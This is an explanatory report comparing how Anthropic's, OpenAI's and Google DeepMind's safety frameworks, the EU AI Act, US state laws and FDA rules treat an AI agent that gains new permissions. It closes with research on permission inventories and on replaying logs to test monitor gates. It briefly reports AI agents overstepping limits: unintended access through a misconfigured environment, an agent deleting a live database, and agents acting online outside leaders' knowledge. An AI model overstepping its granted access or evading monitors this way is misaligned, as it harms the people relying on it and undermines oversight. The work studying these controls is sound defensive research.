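Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, is voluntary and deals only with catastrophic risks. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models and actions as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. The report covers every public model and any internal model that Anthropic has found could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automating research, than the models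 in earlier reports. It always includes internal models that do large-scale research fully autonomously.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model in two cases:

- It publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish.

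When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to that description or record noteworthy changes and report them, generally in the next Risk Report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

The policy's threshold for misalignment in high-stakes settings does include access. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A model could therefore cross the threshold with no change in its abilities if staff gave it more access and came to depend on it. The two extra triggers, by contrast, both compare one model with others.

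### Whether new permissions would set off a trigger at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic has published an analysis of a model, and staff then give the model a credential that lets it start and stop training runs. The first trigger does not apply, because Anthropic has not released a more capable model.

The second trigger is less clear. Read strictly, it compares a model with those Anthropic has already analysed, so a new credential for one of those models would not count, because the model would be compared with itself. A broader reading would compare the model's risks with the new credential against the risks Anthropic described before, and the credential could count. The policy's wording leans towards the strict reading. Its example of what the analysis should cover is how a model's "capabilities and propensities" affect earlier analyses, and it does not mention access.

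Even on the broader reading, the 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that the risk has grown, which may be long after staff grant the credential. The policy sets no deadline for considering whether it has.

The duty to track safeguards could cover the change, but only if a Risk Report had described the limit that staff removed. If the report stated that agents could not control training runs, Anthropic would have to report that they now can. A report that described only how Anthropic monitors its agents would still be accurate after the change, a gap similar to the one in the safety report at San Onofre.

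The new credential is therefore most likely to come up in the next Risk Report. Its authors have to assess the overall level of risk, and careful ones would ask what the agents can now reach. This could take as long as seven months, if staff granted the credential the day after one report's coverage date, Anthropic published that report 30 days later, and the next report followed six months after that.

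### The triggers Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's earlier triggers had numbers in them. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. Either of two conditions was enough:

- **Effective compute had grown fourfold.** This measure combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in method. Twice the computation and a method twice as efficient give 2 × 2 = 4.
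- **Six months of improvements had accumulated since training.** These included fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and better ways of drawing out its abilities.

The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order an assessment at any time.

These conditions measured cumulative change, because they compared each model with the last one that had undergone a full assessment. Three successive improvements of 1.6 times each would have reached the limit (1.6³ ≈ 4.1), although none would have come near it alone. The rule also covered existing models, and Anthropic counted better agent software as an improvement. New tools might therefore have qualified, but a broader credential for an agent that already had its tools probably would not have.

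The six-month condition was originally three months. Anthropic lengthened it in October 2024 because the shorter interval made teams spend time on frequent testing that they could have spent improving the tests. Anthropic (2026) also reports that it completed one set of evaluations three days late and that the extra time produced better results.

Anthropic dropped both conditions in February 2026, when it completely rewrote the policy as version 3.0. The changelog gives no separate reason for dropping them, but Anthropic had already acknowledged their weaknesses. It had said that how to measure effective compute was an open research question, and it used calendar time only because it could not measure the effect of later improvements. By early 2026 it was also finding it harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating research, and it wrote in February that doing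 so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy itself also gives competition as a reason. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This explains why Anthropic no longer promises to meet a fixed safety standard regardless of what its competitors do. Competition is a weaker reason for wanting more freedom over when to assess, because an assessment takes staff time but does not require a company to pause.

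### OpenAI: changes in how a model is used

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach one of the company's capability thresholds, if no existing report on safeguards deals with the resulting risk. OpenAI gives four examples:

- a frontier model that it plans to release
- an agent that substantially advances what AI can do, including a significant agent that only its own staff use
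- a significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model, if this means that the existing report on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies
- a minor update or a smaller copy of a model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

The third example comes close to the FAA's test for a modified aircraft, which is whether the old assessment still holds. New permissions could qualify. The changes OpenAI names are allowing fine-tuning, releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and adding significant features. OpenAI does not name broader internal credentials, but it lists restricted permissions among the safeguards that can show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. If a report relied on such restrictions and staff then removed them, the report would no longer apply.

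The change must still involve a risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A team could give an agent of modest ability the power to delete a company's records without coming near that threshold. The framework was never meant to cover ordinary accidents, so a company that reassesses only when the framework requires it will miss most of them.

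OpenAI has a reasonable way to account for tools that a model gains after testing. It tests each model at its most capable settings, with the best supporting software available and almost no refusals, to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. If staff later give the model the same tools, its capability rating should still be right. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, rates the Astra model this way. It reports that "with the right tools and access", Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

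This approach works best for misuse by outsiders, who can add their own tools. It reveals less about an agent inside a company, because the harm there also depends on which systems the agent can reach, and no test environment includes them all. OpenAI also treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, covers access more directly. OpenAI will update its report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. One of its examples is that the model's use or its integration into OpenAI's own systems materially increases risk. Giving an internal agent a powerful new credential would fit that description. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it also records the foreseeable conditions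 under which its justification might fail, which could include limits on access.

The same document provides for a check every six months on whether to update the reports for the most capable models, but OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. The check would therefore not prompt an update if an agent gained far more access while running on the same model. OpenAI would then depend on somebody noticing the new access and recognising it as a reason to update the report.

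OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates back to 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promises a framework that better reflects "the environments in which [its future models] operate". That could make expanded access a trigger for reassessment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for the research, internal deployment and external deployment stages. People notice when a model moves from one stage to the next, but an agent's access can grow a great deal within the internal deployment stage.

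In early August 2026, OpenAI acted quickly on a trigger its framework did define. After a few days of test results and expert assessments, it concluded that Astra might have reached the highest threshold for cyberattacks. It announced this within a day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. In May and June, staff had seen agents on the internet and let their work continue. The Hugging Face intrusion had put the whole company on alert by August, which may also have sped up its response. The comparison still suggests that staff act faster on a warning sign defined in advance.

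### Google DeepMind, and the three frameworks compared

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, numerical triggers much like Anthropic's.

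Version 3, from September 2025, ties reassessment to the model's abilities instead. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before first deploying it externally, and assesses a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. If a model reaches the capability levels for automating AI research, the company reviews the safety case before large-scale internal deployment as well as before release. The internal review depends on the scale of use, so a small number of agents with very broad access might not trigger it.

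| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) and governance framework | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reassessment | Risk Report every three to six months | A check every six months on whether to update the report on a model | No fixed interval |
| Event that requires one | A significantly more capable public model, or an internal model that poses significantly greater risk | A deployment that could reach a threshold whose risks no existing report covers, or a materially weaker case for accepting a model's risks | A new frontier model, or a version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
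| Do new tools or permissions count? | Not clearly, unless an earlier report described the limit they remove | Yes, if they make an existing report inapplicable or materially increase risk | Not for an unchanged model |
| Does internal use count? | Yes, for models that pose significantly greater risk | Yes, for significant agents and for integrations into OpenAI's systems | Yes, for large-scale use of models that reach the AI research levels |
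| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal advisory group recommends, and the chief executive or a delegate decides | Google's internal governance bodies |

Of the three companies' frameworks, OpenAI's gives the clearest grounds for reassessing a model that has gained new permissions but has not otherwise changed. But all three use words such as "significant", "material" or "meaningful" where Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's earlier rules had a number.

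### Scheduled reports or fixed triggers

The best argument for reassessing on a schedule is that it does not depend on anyone noticing a change, as an event-based trigger does. In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to assess its models, safeguards and overall risk together, including the combined effect of many steps that nobody thought worth reporting.

Schedules also leave time for careful work. In July 2026, Anthropic moved the coverage date to as much as 30 days before publication so that authors would not have to rush to add very recent changes. This should make the reports more thorough, although they will be slightly out of date when they appear.

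Flexible commitments also have defenders outside Anthropic. The research organisation GovAI assessed the February rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it will not follow in practice. A personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the move away from "hard commitments" and points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, which on this view made the old rules less binding than they looked.

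But GovAI also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that Risk Reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, made a related criticism of OpenAI in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It welcomed the attention to misaligned models in internal use, but objected that the sections on safeguards do not specify how much assurance OpenAI needs, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

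Critics favor fixed triggers partly because other people can check them. Anthropic could report that an evaluation was three days late because its policy set a date. Nobody could detect a similar lapse under a rule that applies when the company determines that a model is "significantly" more capable. A vague threshold also leaves the decision to people who may be under pressure to release a product. Boeing's treatment of MCAS as a minor addition shows how that can go wrong.

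Frequent revision weakens the commitments further. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect, and the May version changed the rules on analyses between reports. The board must approve each change, and Anthropic publishes a log that lets outsiders follow the changes, but a trigger may not stay the same long enough for them to see whether it works.

Restoring the old numbers would not address growing permissions, because neither a fourfold increase in effective compute nor six months of fine-tuning measures what an agent can access. The six-month limit would have helped only by prompting another review of the model, and Risk Reports now prompt one about as often. A fixed trigger would have to be based on access to catch a change like the training-run credential.

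### Who decides that a change is significant

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and approves deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, receive the report afterwards. Their approval is required only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk competitors already create.

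Several provisions make it harder to hide a poor decision. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report possible violations anonymously, including to someone other than the officer. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it does not assess whether the decisions were right. It could therefore confirm that Anthropic had published on time without considering whether Anthropic should have analysed a new credential.

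Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report's substance if the Trust asks for one. It must also do so if the report covers a model that the company concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. This second requirement therefore depends on Anthropic's own judgement of whether a model has crossed the threshold. That judgement has already been disputed, because METR's November review found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the part of the threshold concerning the pace of AI progress.

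A reviewer who receives the full report can still judge only what its authors include or reveal in answer to questions. If staff decide that new access is insignificant, the policy does not require them to record that decision, so it may not appear in the next report.

When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework applies, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. They can also overrule the group's recommendations or make decisions without it, and the board can reverse the leaders' decisions. OpenAI records what the group receives and the reasons for the group's decisions, and employees can ask for a summary.

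The group can consider a change only if someone raises it. When OpenAI restarted its tests in July 2026, the leaders in charge did not know about the agents' message board, which other staff had found. Such a finding would naturally go to a specialist team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team the same month, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

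OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include discussions with employees, who could tell the assessors about changes that never reached the advisory group. The programme is a pilot, and it will help with this problem only if the assessors also look at decisions not to reassess.

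Inspectors can sample a nuclear operator's written evaluations. OpenAI's closest equivalent is a security requirement for models that reach its "High" threshold. The company must authorise, document, test and approve changes to its systems, and more than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. Giving an agent a broader credential could well go through this process. But OpenAI's framework does not require approvers to compare the change with the report on the model's safeguards, so they could find it secure and properly documented without checking whether the old safety argument still holds.

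## Laws that require a new assessment when an AI system changes

A company cannot rewrite the law as it can its own safety framework. The European Union and several US states now regulate the most advanced AI models, and US medical device law lets the regulator approve software changes before the manufacturer makes them. A simple case shows how these rules treat growing permissions. A company has an agent that reads the logs of its production systems, the ones its customers and staff depend on, and suggests repairs. The company then gives the agent write access so that it can make the repairs itself, without changing the model.

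### When Europe's Code of Practice requires an updated report

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Developers of the most advanced models must also manage "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread widely through the market or society. They can show that they meet this duty by following the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

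Before putting a model on the market, a company that has signed the Code writes a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It also lists the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

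- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for example through further training, more computing power when it runs, or "access to additional tools".
- People use the model differently, or have integrated it into other systems differently, to a material extent.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
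- New developments suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

"Affordances" are what a model's configuration and surroundings allow it to do. An appendix to the Code lists examples, including access to tools and physical systems and the level of human oversight. A change in an agent's authority or autonomy can therefore be grounds for an update, even without retraining. But new tools do not automatically require an update. The developer has to judge whether the change is material and whether it weakens the case for accepting the risks.

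A developer that deliberately changes a model must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before offering the changed version on the market. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for an update. This looser deadline would usually apply when an AI company gives its own staff's agents a new credential, because the company is not offering anything on the market. The time starts only when the company becomes aware of the problem, and that date can be hard to establish if one team knows and another does not, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion.

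Developers must also send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an updated report on their most capable marketed models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed. The last condition most naturally means that all three must be unchanged, so new permissions would rule out this exemption. But because of the "and/or", a developer could argue that unchanged capabilities are enough, and OpenAI's governance framework takes a similar approach.

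Between full assessments, signatories to the Code carry out lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify in their frameworks. The European Commission suggests basing these trigger points on time, training computation, user access or affordances, among other things. A developer could therefore choose to test a model whenever an agent gains write access to production systems, but the Code does not require this.

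The rules are less clear for models that a developer uses only internally. The first Model Report is due before a model goes on the market, so the developer may have no report to update. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that the Act's exemption for purely internal use does not extend to models with systemic risk. The general duties may therefore apply to these models even though the Code sets no date for their first report.

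The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

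### What counts as a substantial modification

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to choose job applicants or that act as safety components in regulated products. These rules apply to the whole system, including its tools, not only to the model. The provider, usually the company that built the system, must first carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as those on accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

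The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "substantial modification" under the Act as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. A customer who makes such a change takes over the provider's duties. EU guidance on product rules, which Schnurr expects to inform the AI rules, does not require repeat tests of aspects that the change does not affect.

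Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, gives it their attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video. These changes are probably substantial if the original assessment did not cover them. It is less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer only uses the vendor's settings to lower the score an applicant needs to be shortlisted. Lowering the score can change the system's risks without changing its code or training data, much as a new permission can.

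The definition leaves out several kinds of change, including those the provider described in its first assessment. A provider that describes possible future changes broadly will have fewer reasons to reassess later. This is sensible if the provider has tested those changes, but it also encourages providers to write broad descriptions. How well the rule works depends on how closely reviewers examine the changes that the first assessment allows for.

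Cumulative change is another weak point. The European Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, covered "a modification or a series of modifications". The final definition refers only to "a change". A regulator might still treat many small steps as one change, but the definition no longer makes this explicit. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodically checking whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification. He would weigh this against the cost to companies, and he wants routine updates to stay outside the rule. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared, and they have an interest in keeping such costs low.

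A change to one AI system can also cause problems in others that use its output. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software to estimate each patient's surgical risk. A second system uses the score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide when to alert ward staff. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, as its original assessment allowed, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the other two systems may now receive scores unlike those their makers tested them with. The ward alarms could become less reliable, even though none of the three makers has substantially modified its system.

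Most general-purpose assistants have never had a conformity assessment, so there is no baseline to compare a change with. If a developer adds tools and planning abilities, an agent might start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. Schnurr points out that the rule on changing a system's purpose fits this case poorly, because it depends on a person's decision. The Commission's draft guidelines would extend the high-risk category to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, but the draft may still change.

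None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For many older systems, such a change will therefore lead to their first conformity assessment. This gives companies a reason to describe an expansion of permissions as minor, and a company could argue that a broader credential does not alter the system's design.

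### What US states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computation used in training. Its rules are stricter for large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

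Two details limit how far this requirement covers growing permissions. "Deploying" means making a model available to somebody outside the company, so giving an internal agent new access does not require a report. The statute also does not define "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a report.

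SB 53 lets large developers set different thresholds for what counts as a substantial modification, which is weaker than a common definition. But according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a large developer must comply with its own framework as well as publish it. If its framework said that new write access counts as a substantial modification, the developer could not simply ignore that later. The state has much less to enforce if a developer's criteria are vague.

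SB 53 has separate rules for internal use. A large developer's framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a model extensively inside the company (Mayer Brown, 2025). The framework must also cover how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight (DLA Piper, 2025). The developer sends California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025).

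The quarterly summary covers assessments the developer has already made and does not require a new one each time an agent gains access. The law also covers only catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Like OpenAI's framework, it therefore leaves out most ordinary accidents.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California, New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The shorter deadline helps the state respond sooner, but it applies only after an incident has occurred.

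Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might find an expansion of an agent's access that the developer's staff had considered too small to report. Because the audits are annual, the agent could have had that access for most of a year by then.

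### Medical devices: approval for changes planned in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Makers of AI software may want to retrain it often, which could require repeated submissions, so in 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

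The FDA's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make.
- **Modification protocol.** It explains what data it will use, how it will retrain and test the software, what results the new version must achieve, and how it will release the update.
- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

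In a 2019 discussion paper that proposed an early version of this approach, the FDA gave the example of alarm software for intensive care. The software reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm if the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms while detecting at least as many real emergencies. The manufacturer describes in advance how it will collect the data and compare the new version with the old.

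If the retrained software passes these tests, the manufacturer can release it and document the change without a new review. But suppose the manufacturer discovers that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, and wants to offer this to hospitals. The plan covered detecting an emergency, not predicting one, so the manufacturer would need a new FDA review. This would be true even if the new version were better in every way, because nobody had agreed how to test its predictions or considered what doctors might do in response to a wrong one.

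The limits in a plan can also prevent gradual decline. Suppose the software detects 97% of emergencies, and the manufacturer may release any update that lowers the previous version's rate by less than one percentage point. After five updates, the rate could have fallen almost to 92%. The plan can prevent this by instead requiring every version to detect at least 97%.

Such plans suit changes that a manufacturer can specify and test beforehand. They are less useful when a system gains access by accident, as Anthropic's agents did through a misconfigured test environment. They also depend on a regulator with the time and expertise to question them. But they require the manufacturer to define the limits before it has a finished product to defend, and someone outside the company has to accept those limits.

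### How each rule treats write access

The answer in the write-access case depends partly on whether the company developed the model itself or is a customer using someone else's.

| Rule | Does write access require a new assessment? | By whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it materially undermines the case for accepting the model's systemic risks | The model's developer | Before release if it is part of a changed model offered on the market; otherwise within a reasonable time |
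| EU substantial modification, from December 2027 | Only for a high-risk system, if the first assessment did not foresee the access and it affects compliance or the system's purpose | The provider, or a customer that makes the change | Before the modified system goes into service |
| California's SB 53 | Not automatically; it depends on the developer's framework | The large developer | Summaries of any internal-use assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
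| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Not automatically on the basis of access alone | The large developer | Within 72 hours for a report, if a critical safety incident occurs |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Not automatically, but the annual audit might examine it | An independent auditor | Up to a year later |
| FDA change control plan | Only for a medical device, if the access is outside the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer, with review by the FDA | Before release |

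Suppose first that the company is an AI developer and the production systems are its own. The Code gives the clearest reason to reassess. It requires every signatory to consider four risks, including loss of control over a model, and an agent that can alter the developer's systems may have more ways to escape oversight. As with the companies' own frameworks, the duty is clearest if the Model Report relied on read-only access, the limit that staff removed. Under SB 53, the developer would have to follow whatever its framework says about internal use.

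If the company is a bank that uses another developer's model, neither the Code nor SB 53 requires the bank to do anything. The developer might have to reassess if many customers began using its model this way, but it may not know that they have. Schnurr notes that developers who serve many customers through an online interface can rarely see how each one has set up its systems. The Replit customer who lost a live database was in a similar position, and neither rule would have required him or Replit to reassess the agent's access.

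An electricity company might be covered even though the bank is not, because the AI Act's high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of electricity. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council narrowed the meaning of a safety function to exclude software meant solely for automation or efficiency. But a component whose failure endangers people's health or safety still counts as a safety component, so an agent that could cut off power by mistake might be high-risk even if the company only wanted to save its engineers time.

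In a hospital, the same step could mean letting the alarm software change a drug pump's settings. The manufacturer's plan for reducing false alarms would not cover this, and a wrong reading could now harm a patient directly, so the manufacturer would need a new submission before releasing the change.

The rules also differ in what a company must write down if it decides not to reassess. The FDA expects a manufacturer to document why a change needs no new submission, much as a nuclear operator must explain why it needs no licence amendment. Signatories to the Code keep records of "key decisions" in their risk assessments, which the AI Office can ask to see. But if an engineer grants an agent write access without thinking of it as a safety decision, there may be no record of it.

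## Methods for assessing a change before it is made

The laws and company frameworks mostly leave developers to judge whether a new permission matters. In 2026, researchers proposed ways to make that judgement before a change takes effect. Some methods compare what an agent is permitted to do before and after the change, and some predict how much harm the changed agent would do. Others tie an agent's authority to evidence and reduce that authority when the evidence no longer applies. Researchers have tested several of these methods, but rarely on an agent that was gaining authority.

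### Comparing inventories of an agent's authority

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so that a company can find out whether it is running one with a known flaw. It might show that an agent includes a library for sending email, but not whether the agent may send one without approval. Dutta and Moharir designed AgentRiskBOM, published in June 2026, to record what an agent may do. It is a structured file that covers:

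- the agent's tools, what each can change and how risky it is
- its credentials and how much they cover
- the data it can read and what it keeps in memory
- its level of autonomy, its approval rules and any emergency stop
- the other agents it can hand work to
- the logs it leaves behind

Because the entries have a fixed format, a program can compare two versions of the file and flag changes such as a new tool, a wider permission, more autonomy, longer-lasting memory, a missing approval step, disabled logging or a different model provider. If the coding assistant that began by reading issues in one repository received a token for all repositories, the program would flag the token even if the task description stayed the same. A team can run the comparison before every release. It can also compare each new version with the file from the last full assessment, which would show the total change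 since then.

To test the software, Dutta and Moharir wrote inventories for 13 open-source agents, including OpenHands and AutoGPT, and made up to three random changes to each. The software found all 33 changes and correctly identified each one's type. This is an easy test, because they changed the inventories directly, and a program that compares two lists ought to find every difference. It doesn't show whether an inventory matches what the agent can reach, and Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that incomplete entries can hide a risk.

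The comparison would therefore probably have missed the main causes of the 2026 test incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, where agents had access that nobody meant to grant. The method is better suited to deliberate changes, such as the broad approval rules that users of coding agents save.

An agent can also become more dangerous while its inventory stays the same. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that moves from editing and testing to sending its changes to a shared repository. The agent has the same model and tools, but its mistakes can now affect other people's work, much as database access on Replit became dangerous once an app held live data. AgentRiskBOM also records whether an agent has lasting memory but not what that memory contains, so it would not show an attacker's instruction that the agent had saved as a rule.

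A company could avoid such gaps by cancelling an agent's permissions whenever anything about the agent changes, even a single byte. But this would also cancel permissions after many harmless changes, as Zhang and Zhang point out, so someone still has to work out which changes matter.

### Predicting harm from existing logs

A team that has noticed a change could simply try it, but a live trial exposes users to the risk it is meant to measure. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, start instead from the logs of an agent already at work. In their main example, a second model, the monitor, gives each of a coding agent's tool calls a risk score. A rule called a gate then uses the score to run the call, stop the task, or refuse the call and let the agent try something else. The company wants to change the gate and needs to know how much harm the agent would do afterwards. The method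 has five steps:

1. The company writes down the change, how it will count a stopped task, and how much harm it will accept.
2. Software replays each recorded task, or episode. It applies the old and new rules to the same recorded inputs until the rules give different answers.
3. If the rules agree throughout, the recorded outcome stands. If the new rule stops the task, the company uses the value it chose for a stop.
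4. If the agent would carry on in a way that the log does not contain, the company looks for similar recorded cases, reruns the episode from that point, or calculates the best and worst possible outcomes.
5. The company compares the predicted harm, including its uncertainty, with the limit it set at the start.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented episode of four calls, which the monitor scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The current gate let all four run. The company is considering a gate that stops the task at any score above 0.94. The new gate would also let the first two calls run, but it would end the task at the third.

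The new gate would have prevented the harm if the fourth call caused it, but would have acted too late if the second call did. A log that records only that the episode ended in harm does not show which call caused it, however many episodes it contains. In one test with 300 episodes, Zhao and colleagues could show that a stopping gate kept the harm rate to at most 6.4% when the log recorded harm at each step. Without that record, they could show only that the rate was at most 15.9%.

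Many companies may lack suitable logs. Dutta and Moharir scored 13 agents on whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident, and the coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100.

Suppose the new gate refuses the third call but lets the agent try again. The recorded fourth call no longer reliably shows what the agent would do next, because the agent made that call without having been refused. After a refusal, the agent might give up, find a safe way to finish, or try something worse. The episode therefore has to go into the group that needs more evidence.

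### When a log is not enough

Zhao and colleagues tested two retry gates on a coding agent in a sandbox. They counted an episode as harmful if the agent broke one of the sandbox's rules. They would approve a gate only if they could show, with 95% confidence, that at most 25% of episodes were harmful and that the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks. Their log held 7,200 episodes in which every call had been allowed to run.

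| | First gate | Second gate |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the gate refuses a call | 14% | 41% |
| Possible harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate after targeted reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in a live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The lower end of each range assumes that the agent does no further harm after a refusal, and the upper end assumes that it breaks a rule whenever it gets another chance. Both ranges include the 25% limit, so the log was not enough to make either decision.

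The researchers had saved a copy of the sandbox before every high-scoring call. They restarted only the episodes in which a gate would have refused a call, and let the agent continue from the saved copy. Among the episodes whose outcome they could not determine from the log, about a third turned out to be harmful for the first gate and about a sixth for the second. The decision on each gate matched the one from the live test.

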